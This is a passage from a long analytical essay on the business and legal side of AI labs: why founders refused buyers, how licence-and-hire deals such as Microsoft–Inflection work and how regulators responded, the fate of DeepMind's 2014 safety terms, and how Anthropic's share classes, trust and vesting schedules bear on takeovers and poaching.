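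The known cases exaggerate how often a refusal leads to poaching. In two of the five, staff were poached after the refusal, and the poaching helped make the refusal public. A start-up looking for investors also benefits from leaking that Meta wanted to buy it.

### Do the stated reasons explain the refusals?

Access to funding explains these decisions about as well as principle does. SSI was in the middle of a funding round when Meta made its offer, and Thinking Machines raised $2 billion the same summer. Amazon had promised Anthropic billions, and OpenAI was reportedly negotiating a very large round with SoftBank when Musk bid. DeepMind, whose chief executive was tired of raising money, was the only one of the five to sell. Based on Graebner and Eisenhardt's interviews, one would expect the same pattern at companies with no safety mission.

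A founder with plenty of cash gives up little by refusing an offer and may get a better price later. OpenAI's nonprofit rejected Musk's $97.4 billion bid, and in the October 2025 restructuring it received a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion, and kept control of the company. Directors who cared only about the value of the nonprofit's holdings could have rejected the bid too. The board also had reason to be suspicious of Musk, who ran a competing AI company and was suing them. Its appeal to its mission may have been sincere, but the refusal doesn't show that.

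The price explanation is harder to check for SSI, which has published no valuation since April 2025. The role of computing power is easier to check. CTech describes SSI as one of the largest outside customers for Google's AI chips at the time of the bid, and Kahn and Goldman point out that a lab with no customers can use most of its capacity for research. Sutskever's remark that SSI had the computing power it needed was therefore plausible, and a year later Nvidia offered ten times as much without buying the company. Meta could have provided more computing power sooner, but SSI didn't have to sell to get it. The refusal was therefore more sensible, but it is also weaker evidence of how much Sutskever would sacrifice for his mission.

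Sutskever opposed the proposed 2023 merger, which would have put a safety-focused rival in charge of OpenAI, and two years later he refused Meta. If his main concern were to keep powerful AI out of careless hands, he might have welcomed the merger. Either a general dislike of giving up control to another company or a belief that his own approach to safety was better than anyone else's would explain both decisions, and outsiders cannot tell which it was. In 2023 he was also only one of several directors, and OpenAI's survival was at stake.

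Amodei's decision not to merge is hard to explain by a wish for either kind of control, because the merger would have given him authority over both companies, including their safety decisions. The practical obstacles seem the most likely reason. The case shows that a safety-focused lab can pass up a merger on favourable terms, even when it would reduce the number of competitors and put a careful leader in charge, which is the argument for merging.

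Avoiding pressure to release products is the reason that best fits SSI's behaviour. SSI went more than two years without releasing a model, which few buyers would have tolerated, and Meta reportedly put Gross in charge of products when it hired him. But refusing a buyer doesn't remove all of the pressure. Globes reports an estimate that some of SSI's investors were pushing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. Nvidia's interests are a little different, because it can profit from selling processors to SSI even if SSI sells nothing. Product pressure can't have been the main concern at Thinking Machines, which released its first product, a tool for adapting existing models, within months of Meta's approach.

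None of the founders publicly gave loyalty to staff as the main reason, although Sutskever mentioned his team. Loyalty could have been a reason to sell or to refuse. A sale at $32 billion would have given an employee who owned 0.1% of SSI up to $32 million, while a refusal protected a job they might have preferred to one at Meta. If Gross was the only person to leave for Meta, most of the staff either agreed with Sutskever or expected their shares to be worth more later.

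Staff at Thinking Machines first refused offers and then began to leave. The contrast with SSI, which faced the same bidder, is slight evidence that SSI's mission helped hold its team together. But SSI is far more secretive, and reporters could easily miss departures by people less famous than Gross.

DeepMind is the best test of founders' motives because its founders chose between two buyers, so a wish to stay independent can't explain their preference. Greed can't explain it either if reports that Facebook offered richer terms are right. The founders seem to have accepted less money for themselves from Google, which agreed to an ethics board to oversee the technology. But Google also offered more computing power and a leader whom Hassabis found more convincing, so the ethics board may not have been decisive. The account of Facebook's offer also comes largely from the people who rejected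 it, speaking years later.

A refusal would be more informative if SSI needed what the buyer offered. If SSI were short of money or chips and Sutskever still turned down a buyer with plenty of both, it would be hard to explain his refusal by hopes of a better price or access to computing elsewhere. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether he refused for the sake of safety or to keep control.

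## Reported sales: licence-and-hire deals and the sale of DeepMind

A completed deal usually leaves more evidence than a refusal, because it produces contracts and sometimes an official investigation. Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection is the best documented licence-and-hire deal. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) obtained internal papers from both companies. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), explains how the deal worked, although the published version omits the sums and many of the plans.

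### How a deal works

The letter of intent is dated 1 March 2024, when Inflection was about two years old. Microsoft paid for a waiver in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any right to sue over the hiring, and made its job offers conditional on getting it.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Inflection's employees. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive and earlier a co-founder of DeepMind, became chief executive of a new division called Microsoft AI. Karén Simonyan, who co-founded Inflection with him, became the division's chief scientist. The other employees decided for themselves whether to accept, and the deal didn't depend on how many did.

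Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

The remaining terms helped Inflection. Microsoft increased the company's existing line of credit and lifted restrictions on how it could spend the money. Microsoft also lent Inflection some of the engineers it had just hired, for a transition period. The deal became public on 19 March, 18 days after the date of the letter. US merger review alone can take longer than that.

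The start-up can then pass the fee on to its investors, for example by paying a dividend or buying back their shares. Inflection used its fee to pay off investors, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*.

### Who gets the money

In the earlier example, investors put $400 million into a start-up for 40% of the shares. Suppose the buyer instead pays a $500 million licence fee and hires 40 of the 100 employees. If the start-up pays out the whole fee and the investors still get their $400 million back first, $100 million is left for the ordinary shares. An employee with 0.1% of the ordinary shares, all vested, gets $100,000. A colleague who was promised the same number of shares but joined eleven months ago hasn't reached the cliff and gets nothing.

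Even the $100,000 isn't certain, because the fee belongs to the company and the directors may want to keep some of it to keep the company running. If they hold back $60 million, the fully vested employee gets $40,000.

The buyer also has to pay the people it hires. Say it promises them $1 billion in total, an average of $25 million each, so that it spends $1.5 billion altogether. If it had bought the whole company for that amount, the investors would have done better to take their 40%, which is $600 million. That would have left $900 million for the ordinary shares, and the employee with 0.1% of them would have received $900,000.

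| | Licence-and-hire deal | Full purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $400 million | $600 million |
| All ordinary shares | $100 million | $900 million |
| New pay for the 40 people hired | $1 billion | – |
| Employee with 0.1% of ordinary shares, fully vested, not hired | $100,000 | $900,000 |

The buyer spends the same amount either way, excluding anything it would pay to keep staff after a purchase. Founders usually own a large part of the ordinary shares, so much of what they lose as shareholders comes back to them as pay. The investors and the 60 employees who don't get an offer receive none of that pay. Hutchinson finds that in real deals, too, the gains often go mainly to the founders and engineers who move.

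A liquidation preference gives investors first claim on the money, but it normally applies when a company is sold or closed, so it may not cover a licence deal. Hutchinson suggests that investors could write contracts that treat these deals as sales, or that let them veto a deal or force an auction. She also suggests they might take a share of a founder's future earnings, as Hollywood talent agents do.

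### What happened to the start-ups

| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What the start-up did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all staff | Turned to business customers |
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | Not disclosed | Founders and about 66% of staff | Continued under new managers |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders and some researchers | Kept its chatbot, with more use of other companies' models |
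| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Founders and some researchers | Sold itself to Cognition |

Inflection aimed to create "a personal AI for everyone", and its chatbot, Pi, was meant to be an emotionally intelligent companion. The CMA found that the team continued to work on consumer AI at Microsoft, where it worked on the Copilot assistant. In that respect, the team was still pursuing Inflection's original aim. After the team left, Inflection appointed a new chief executive and concentrated on selling its models to businesses. In August 2024 it announced that it would limit the number of messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power.

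Inflection's investors seem to have made a small profit. Hutchinson cites an estimate that early investors would get back 1.5 times their $225 million and later ones 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. Those returns would total about $1.77 billion, nearly three times the $650 million Microsoft reportedly paid for the licence and waiver. If the estimate is right, most of the money must have come from elsewhere, such as unspent funds. The CMA mentions that Microsoft also took over computing clusters, but the price isn't public.

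According to American Action Forum, Adept had been worth more than $1 billion, and 66% of its staff moved. Adept had originally planned to build its own general-purpose models as well as software agents for businesses. When it announced the deal, it said that doing both would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. The smaller company kept working on agents and gave up building its own general-purpose models.

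Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer had left Google in frustration before starting the company, and the 2024 deal brought him back. Investors reportedly received 2.5 times what they had put in. Character.AI said that most of its staff would stay and that it would make more use of models built by others, although its founders had wanted to build the whole system themselves.

Google made Shazeer a co-leader of its Gemini models. Nolan reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026, 22 months after the deal. The $2.7 billion Google spent, which also paid for other researchers, a licence and the investors' profit, works out at more than $120 million for each month he stayed. Google may still think it was a good deal, since even a small improvement to Gemini could be worth what it paid. But a buyer that spends billions to get around a start-up's investors still can't stop the person it wanted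 from eventually leaving. OpenAI could hire Shazeer like any other Google employee, without buying a licence or paying investors.

In the Windsurf deal, Google hired the two co-founders and part of the research and development team, according to a letter from three Democratic senators to the US competition authorities (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). Reports at the time put the number at about 40 of some 250 employees. Cognition bought the rest of the company days later and said that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds and have their vesting cliff waived. On those terms, the employee with eleven months' service in the invented example would have received something. Nothing in the form of the deal protects her, so what she receives depends heavily on what the people in charge afterwards choose to do.

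In the largest deal of this kind so far, Nvidia licensed the technology of the chipmaker Groq in December 2025 and hired its chief executive and chief operating officer. CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* gives the price as $17 billion, while *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to* (2026), from Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, gives it as $20 billion. According to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*, Groq still sells cloud computing and in August 2026 was raising $350 million, partly from Nvidia.

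### Why founders sold, and whether a safety-focused company would

The cost of computing is the reason given most often. Microsoft told the CMA that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to pay for developing Inflection's models. Adept gave a similar reason for changing its plans. Inside a large company, the same researchers could use far more computing power without raising money for it.

Inflection also had a commercially weak product. Its model did about as well as many rivals on standard tests, but its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of 14 by UK web visits in February 2024, and its share wasn't growing. Several competitors told the CMA that they hardly knew the company. Character.AI's chatbot, by contrast, had more UK visits than Claude that month.

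The investors' wish to get their money back is harder to separate from the other two reasons. A start-up that can't afford its next model can't easily raise more money either, and its investors may then prefer a modest but certain return. But investors don't always start the process. One person the CMA interviewed said Inflection decided on the deal after Suleyman made clear what he wanted to do. The published decision omits what he wanted.

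A safety-focused company also has to pay for computing, which may be harder if it refuses to sell products early. SSI has managed so far because investors and Nvidia have been willing to pay. It has no customers to lose, but it also has no sales to show investors who begin to doubt its research. Its investors may be more patient than Inflection's, but those who bought in at a valuation of $32 billion need a very large success to make a good return.

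A board can refuse to sell a company but can't stop its leaders from leaving, so a safety-focused company is much less vulnerable to a licence-and-hire deal if its founders remain committed than if they have lost interest.

None of this shows that the start-ups would have failed if they had stayed independent. The CMA compared the deal with Inflection's situation just before it, because nobody had proposed a different comparison, and concluded that Inflection was unlikely to become a stronger competitor. That may well have been right, but the same web data put both Claude and Pi between 0% and 5% of UK visits in February 2024, and Anthropic went on to become one of the leading labs. The two shares may already have differed a lot within that range, and Claude moved into the 5–10% range the next month while Pi stayed where it was. Even so, a small market share in early 2024 was poor evidence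 that a lab would not become a strong competitor.

### Why buyers like these deals

Speed is an obvious attraction of licence-and-hire deals. Hutchinson gives the example of Penguin Random House, which agreed to buy a rival publisher, Simon & Schuster, in 2020. Nearly two years later a court blocked the purchase, and Penguin Random House had to pay the seller $200 million. An AI lab that waited two years for a team would get it several model generations too late.

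Buyers can also leave behind the parts of a company they don't want. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. By hiring the team directly, Microsoft avoided having to shut down or sell these assets.

*Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) reviews the economic arguments. Critics worry that a large company may use such a deal to remove a future competitor, hoard talent or gain power over wages. Warren and colleagues add that the deals concentrate the industry further, which could raise prices and slow innovation.

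One defence of these deals is that founders and investors take risks partly because a larger company may buy them out, and that some products need a larger company to reach the market. Caminade and colleagues cite Android, which came from a start-up with fewer than ten employees that was close to shutting down when Google bought it. They also point out that engineers may be less willing to join a start-up if moving to a large company later becomes harder.

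The legal scholars Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, whose work the review discusses, argue that licence-and-hire deals became common because regulators had made ordinary acquisitions harder. They think investors did well out of the Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI deals, and that stricter rules could reduce investment in new companies. But investors in Prompt AI, whose staff Apple hired in 2025, reportedly didn't recover all their money.

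Defenders also point out that the licences are usually non-exclusive, so other companies can still license the technology, but this matters little in AI. Hutchinson thinks such a licence is worth far less to anyone else once the engineers have gone, and the CMA found that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it.

The argument that start-ups need a way to sell is a good reason for regulators to approve many of these deals. It is a weaker reason to exempt the deals from review, because a regulator can review a deal and still approve it, as the UK authority did with Inflection.

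### How competition authorities have responded

Microsoft argued that it had not taken over a business. It said it had hired individuals who chose to resign, that others had gone elsewhere, and that Inflection still owned its products and could do what it liked with them. On this view, Microsoft had bought "factors of production", much as if it had advertised the jobs and bought some equipment.

UK law gives the CMA power over a deal when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise as the activities of a business or part of them. The legal form of the deal isn't decisive, so the CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have got by hiring people and buying assets separately. The CMA decided that it had, because Microsoft received a team that already shared projects and ways of working and could start on Microsoft's products immediately.

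The CMA concluded that hiring the core team, with its know-how, would have been enough on its own to count as taking over an enterprise. The licence strengthened the case. By that reasoning, the CMA might also be able to investigate a lab that poached most of a rival's researchers as a group without a licence. The other legal tests would still have to be met, such as a combined share of at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Microsoft easily met that test because the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of its business.

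The CMA then cleared the deal, since Inflection had not been putting much competitive pressure on Microsoft or anyone else. The CMA's formal inquiry began on 16 July 2024 and took about seven weeks. The staff had already moved, so the inquiry didn't delay the deal. An order to reverse it would have been hard to carry out, because no authority can make engineers return to their old employer.

The United States has moved more slowly. Rohit Chopra, then a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner, warned in 2021 that technology companies might be designing deals to avoid having to notify regulators. Hutchinson writes that the FTC's inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals appear to have stalled after the change of administration in 2025.

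In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies should have notified it of AI acqui-hires, but that it couldn't write one rule to fit every case, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). The FTC may not need a new rule, because an existing one forbids companies from structuring a deal to escape notification. But it would have to prove that this was the deal's purpose, which is difficult. A buyer can reply that it chose this form because it wanted some of the people and none of the products, and the contracts would look the same either way.

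In March, the FTC's top antitrust official went further, saying that these deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The remark was not a legal finding, and the FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over any of these deals by early December 2026.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid merger review of the Groq deal. The Indian Express reports that people who know about the inquiry told the *New York Times* it could end in a fine but probably wouldn't undo the deal. Nvidia replied that the law is meant to encourage start-ups and to protect workers' freedom to pursue their dreams.

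A fine alone would be a weak deterrent, because a buyer might easily pay it to get a team several months sooner. In 2025 the maximum penalty for failing to notify was $53,088 a day. A year of violation would cost about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of a $17 billion deal.

Hutchinson traces the problem to US competition law's assumption that whoever legally controls a company also controls what it does. That used to be true, so the law could look mainly at transfers of ownership. Licence-and-hire deals separate legal control from control over the company's work. She thinks large companies could make merger review largely ineffective if nobody stops them, but she also warns against rules that would discourage innovation. She expects more scrutiny of deals that leave the start-up without a serious business to run.

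Stricter review would help a safety-focused lab only indirectly, because competition authorities judge deals by their effects on prices, choice and innovation. On those grounds, they could block a deal that would have put a team under more careful management, or approve one that ended a start-up's safety research.

### What became of DeepMind's protections

Founders who sell a whole company can ask the buyer for promises about safety, as DeepMind's founders did when they chose Google's offer in 2014. Before the sale, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", according to 9to5Google, which relays a profile in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind ever created. Google also reportedly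 promised the founders not to put their technology to military use.

The terms were remarkable because Google agreed to give up control of what might be its most valuable acquisition. But Google hasn't published the agreement, so outsiders can't check who could appoint the board's members or what would happen if Google ignored the board.

DeepMind's leaders evidently wanted more protection than this, because they later negotiated for a more independent legal structure. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis told staff that the effort was over, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It isn't clear whether this was the board promised in 2014, which was supposed to restrain Google.

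Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis led the combined group, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress, as The Verge reported in *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. The merger gave Hassabis more people and computing power but also tied DeepMind to Google's race with OpenAI.

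The effect on research became visible over the next few years. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers and made others harder to publish. The reported aim was to stop competitors from using the research, though embargoes can also benefit safety if they keep dangerous methods from spreading. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". By July 2026 DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors, some of them to Gemini.

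In February 2025 Google also dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. This suggests that the 2014 terms no longer had much influence on company policy, or that Hassabis had changed his mind about them. It doesn't prove that Google broke those terms, because the pledge was separate from whatever Google had promised DeepMind.

When Hassabis became chairman in August 2026, he also became chief scientist of DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, as he and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the lab and reports to Pichai. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that this changed little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day. If so, the founder's control had weakened well before the announcement.

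Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence felt close at hand, the situation the 2014 agreement was reportedly written for. In their messages, neither he nor Pichai mentioned an ethics board or said who would control such a system. A staff announcement about new jobs might leave this out even if the agreement were still in force. But if the board has sole control, it is odd that the public still doesn't know who sits on it.

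The protections that lasted longest were informal. Hassabis led DeepMind for more than twelve years after the sale, and for much of that time Google paid for research with little prospect of early profit. AlphaFold came out of that period and earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. A founder who mainly wanted time and money for science could reasonably regard the sale as a success. There is much less evidence that the written safety terms ever stopped Google from doing something it wanted. A founder negotiating a similar sale today should probably insist on a board whose members the buyer can't choose, and on terms that someone outside the company can read and enforce.

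DeepMind might also have done worse without Google. An independent DeepMind might have kept its own rules but run out of money before it built AlphaFold. Or it might have found backers as patient as those who later funded SSI, although few investors in 2014 would have put billions of dollars into a laboratory with no product.

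## How filings and contracts hold a company and its staff

Google has never published the terms it gave DeepMind's founders. Anthropic had to describe its own arrangements publicly before it could list on the stock market, and did so in a prospectus filed on 26 October 2026, just over three weeks before its shares began trading. A prospectus is better evidence than most press reports about AI labs, because investors can sue a company over a false statement in it and a deliberate lie can be a crime. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning, though, that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy.

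Filings and contracts show who holds a power, but not what will happen when someone uses it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but nothing in the company's documents suggested that he would be back within a week. The terms can also change late. A deal lawyer compared Anthropic's seven drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) and found that the first gave the founders no special share.

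### Who can refuse a buyer

Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
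| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most questions put to shareholders. The seven co-founders control it while owning a fairly small part of the company. Financial Express lists their holdings at about 243 million shares each. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a block of 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company, so the total is about 17 billion and the founders own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They would then own about 2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can decide how the Class F share votes.

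Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as summarised in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). In the talent-hoarding model, buying a stake helps a firm only if the stake gives it some power to block a sale to a rival. Amazon's and Google's stakes carry no vote that would let them do this, although Anthropic's suppliers have other rights under their contracts.

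The trust's power comes from choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It also can't dismiss the chief executive, although a board can. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. One of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority.

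The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus and found that the votes attached to employees' Class E shares depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged a large number of shares therefore has far more say than a colleague who plans to keep hers.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors a legal reason to turn down a high price. The board of an ordinary Delaware company normally has to seek the best price once it decides to sell control for cash. Anthropic's directors must balance price against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. They could probably defend choosing a lower bid with better safety terms, but the law doesn't require them to choose it. In a listed company, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the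 balance.

### A hostile bid for Anthropic

Suppose a larger technology company wants to buy Anthropic and the board refuses to negotiate. The bidder offers shareholders 50% more than the market price, and everyone accepts except the founders and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds the 5% block. Amazon's and Google's shares gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but those votes still count within the 49.9%. The bidder would own about 85% of Anthropic but could not elect any directors if four founders opposed it.

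Under Delaware's default rules, which a company's charter can tighten, the board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The trust's four directors could approve or reject the deal by themselves, so the three directors chosen by the general vote would need at least one of the four to join them. The Class F share could then pass or defeat the merger in the shareholder vote.

A sale therefore needs the consent of at least four founders, and the directors chosen by the trust must support it or at least be divided. Ordinary investors don't need to consent. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the prospectus warns the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors.

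The trust might also get an early warning. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), Anthropic's charter before the listing required the company to notify the trust before a majority of the shares changed hands. Such notice would give the trust time to replace a director who seemed likely to support a deal it opposed.

The bidder's best remaining option is to win over four founders. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a 50% premium would add $10 billion. After the 80% pledge, the founder would keep $2 billion of that and charities would get $8 billion. The pledge weakens the personal incentive to sell, since someone who already has several billion dollars may not care about another two, but $8 billion for causes she believes in could still be a serious reason to sell.

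### What changes as the founders leave

A founder loses her place in Founder LLC if she quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each member has one vote, so six members could tie even if everyone voted, while seven could tie only if someone abstained. If no majority agrees, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide.

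| Members of Founder LLC | Votes needed to block a sale | Members a bidder must win over to prevent a block |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

These numbers apply if every member votes and nobody has replaced those who left, although the filing provides for successors. A rival that hired one founder would gain her skills and also make a tie possible among the other six. If they split evenly, a bidder that had bought most of the Class A shares would win the shareholder vote, but it would still need the board's approval.

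The Class F share disappears once there have been fewer than three members for 90 days, and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. The Class A holders then control the whole general vote, and the board divides into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against takeovers that The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes. As long as the trust kept its four of the seven seats, a bidder could win at most three. If the trust's share had also disappeared, the bidder would need to win at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the board.

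The trust's share has no expiry date, so power over a sale should gradually pass from the founders to the trust. Nobody can know who the trustees will be by then. In November 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the chief executive of a health charity. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### Whether the structure protects the mission

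Anthropic argues that its founders have shown they will give up revenue for safety. In the filing, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says it has chosen not to build image and video generators, which would sell well, so that it can keep its computing power for research and safety. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Investors who could replace the board might have objected to both decisions.

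According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", which gives investors an obvious reason to complain. Stuart Riddick of the fund manager Aberdeen accepts that founder control can protect long-term investment. But he argues in *Anthropic Börsengang zeigt, warum Governance gerade bei KI-Unternehmen besonders wichtig ist* that a company that takes away shareholders' usual rights owes them more openness, including an account of who interprets the mission and what happens if they get it wrong. Weak voting rights needn't make shares a bad investment. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of share since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. This may be because the most promising companies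 are the ones that can attract investors despite offering weak voting rights.

The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry about guardians whom nobody can remove. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, summarises their history of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 after agreeing that independent directors would protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee, but Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried thought Anthropic's structure was better because, before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, and he expected that threat to keep the trustees moderate.

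People worried about safety had criticised the same feature. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust may be unable to do anything shareholders dislike, because they can overrule it. Both criticisms are reasonable, and no design can fully answer both, because any means of restraining the trustees can also be used to bypass them.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. This is probably better for safety than giving investors that power, because employees who have pledged much of their wealth to charity seem less likely to vote for whatever raises the share price. But they also seem unlikely to oppose the founders. The trust is therefore a strong barrier to an outside buyer but a much weaker check on the founders.

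Anthropic's seven founders are a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* doubts that they will, and reports that former employees found the company's view of existential risk hard to contradict. The founders have stayed together for more than five years, which is consistent with both that worry and the company's claim that they work well together.

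Even a board that used its powers correctly might be unable to enforce its decision. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the staff could threaten to follow him, as OpenAI's staff did when its board dismissed Sam Altman. In TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said she could imagine a similar crisis there.

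### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, holds the power to refuse a buyer. It appoints every director of the business, and one of its committees can veto decisions on safety grounds. A buyer would have to persuade the Foundation, but not a second group like Anthropic's founders.

On paper, this protects the mission more strongly than Anthropic's arrangement does, because the Foundation appoints the company's whole board. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they would be overseeing themselves. Fried told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board. He also said it wouldn't surprise him if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general to change the arrangement if it made a stock-market listing difficult.

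SSI is private and has filed no prospectus, so outsiders don't know how its votes are divided. Fried and Reiter note that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati gave their new companies a guardian of the kind OpenAI had. SSI's independence may depend mostly on Sutskever. That was enough when Meta made its offer, but a founder who can refuse any buyer can usually accept one later, and SSI has no trust or foundation to stop him.

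### The price of leaving

None of these defences prevents a rival from hiring a company's staff. An employee's main financial reason to stay is the shares she hasn't yet earned. Suppose she has been promised $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. She gives up $3 million if she leaves after one year but only $1 million if she leaves after three, so it costs a rival much less to compensate her for the loss.

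| Time served | Forfeited if the share price hasn't changed | Forfeited if the price has tripled | Forfeited with a new $1 million grant each year and no price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $3 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| 2 years | $2 million | $6 million | $3.75 million |
| 3 years | $1 million | $3 million | $3.25 million |
| 4 years | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 million |

The last column assumes that the company makes a further grant on each anniversary, also vesting over four years. Employees then always have unvested grants to lose by leaving. If the company relies on the original grant alone, they have nothing left to lose after four years unless it makes a new offer.

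A rising share price gives staff more to lose by leaving, at no extra cost to the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and its listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, some 24 times as much. At that ratio, a $4 million grant from March 2025 would have been worth about $98 million at the listing. An employee who left then, with 28 of the 48 months of vesting still to go, would have forfeited about $57 million. The new shares issued in between reduce these figures considerably, but forfeiting even half that amount would make most job offers look poor.

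By contrast, if a recruit who joined just before the listing got $4 million in shares at $83 and the price then halved, a rival could replace everything she had yet to earn for $2 million or less. The company could therefore have two equally good engineers, one of whom would cost a rival more than ten times as much to hire as the other.

### Bonuses, non-competes and pledges

OpenAI has used special grants as well as ordinary vesting to retain staff. In August 2025, shortly after Meta's hiring campaign, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving one-time awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, payable over two years. Such an award works best as a temporary measure, since staff have less money left to stay for after each payment and may come to expect another award.

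A company can loosen the terms that hold its staff to attract recruits. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its six-month vesting cliff, so that recruits would start earning shares immediately. This makes an offer from OpenAI less risky for someone worried about an early dismissal, but it also weakens OpenAI's hold on new staff, who can leave in the first few months and keep the shares they have earned.

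Rivals can offer sign-on shares to cover what a recruit forfeits. Microsoft reportedly hired about two dozen people from DeepMind, and Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, puts Microsoft's sign-on stock for top engineers at nearly $2 million. In the simple four-year example, that would almost cover the shares forfeited by leaving after two years, but it would fall far short if those shares had tripled in value.

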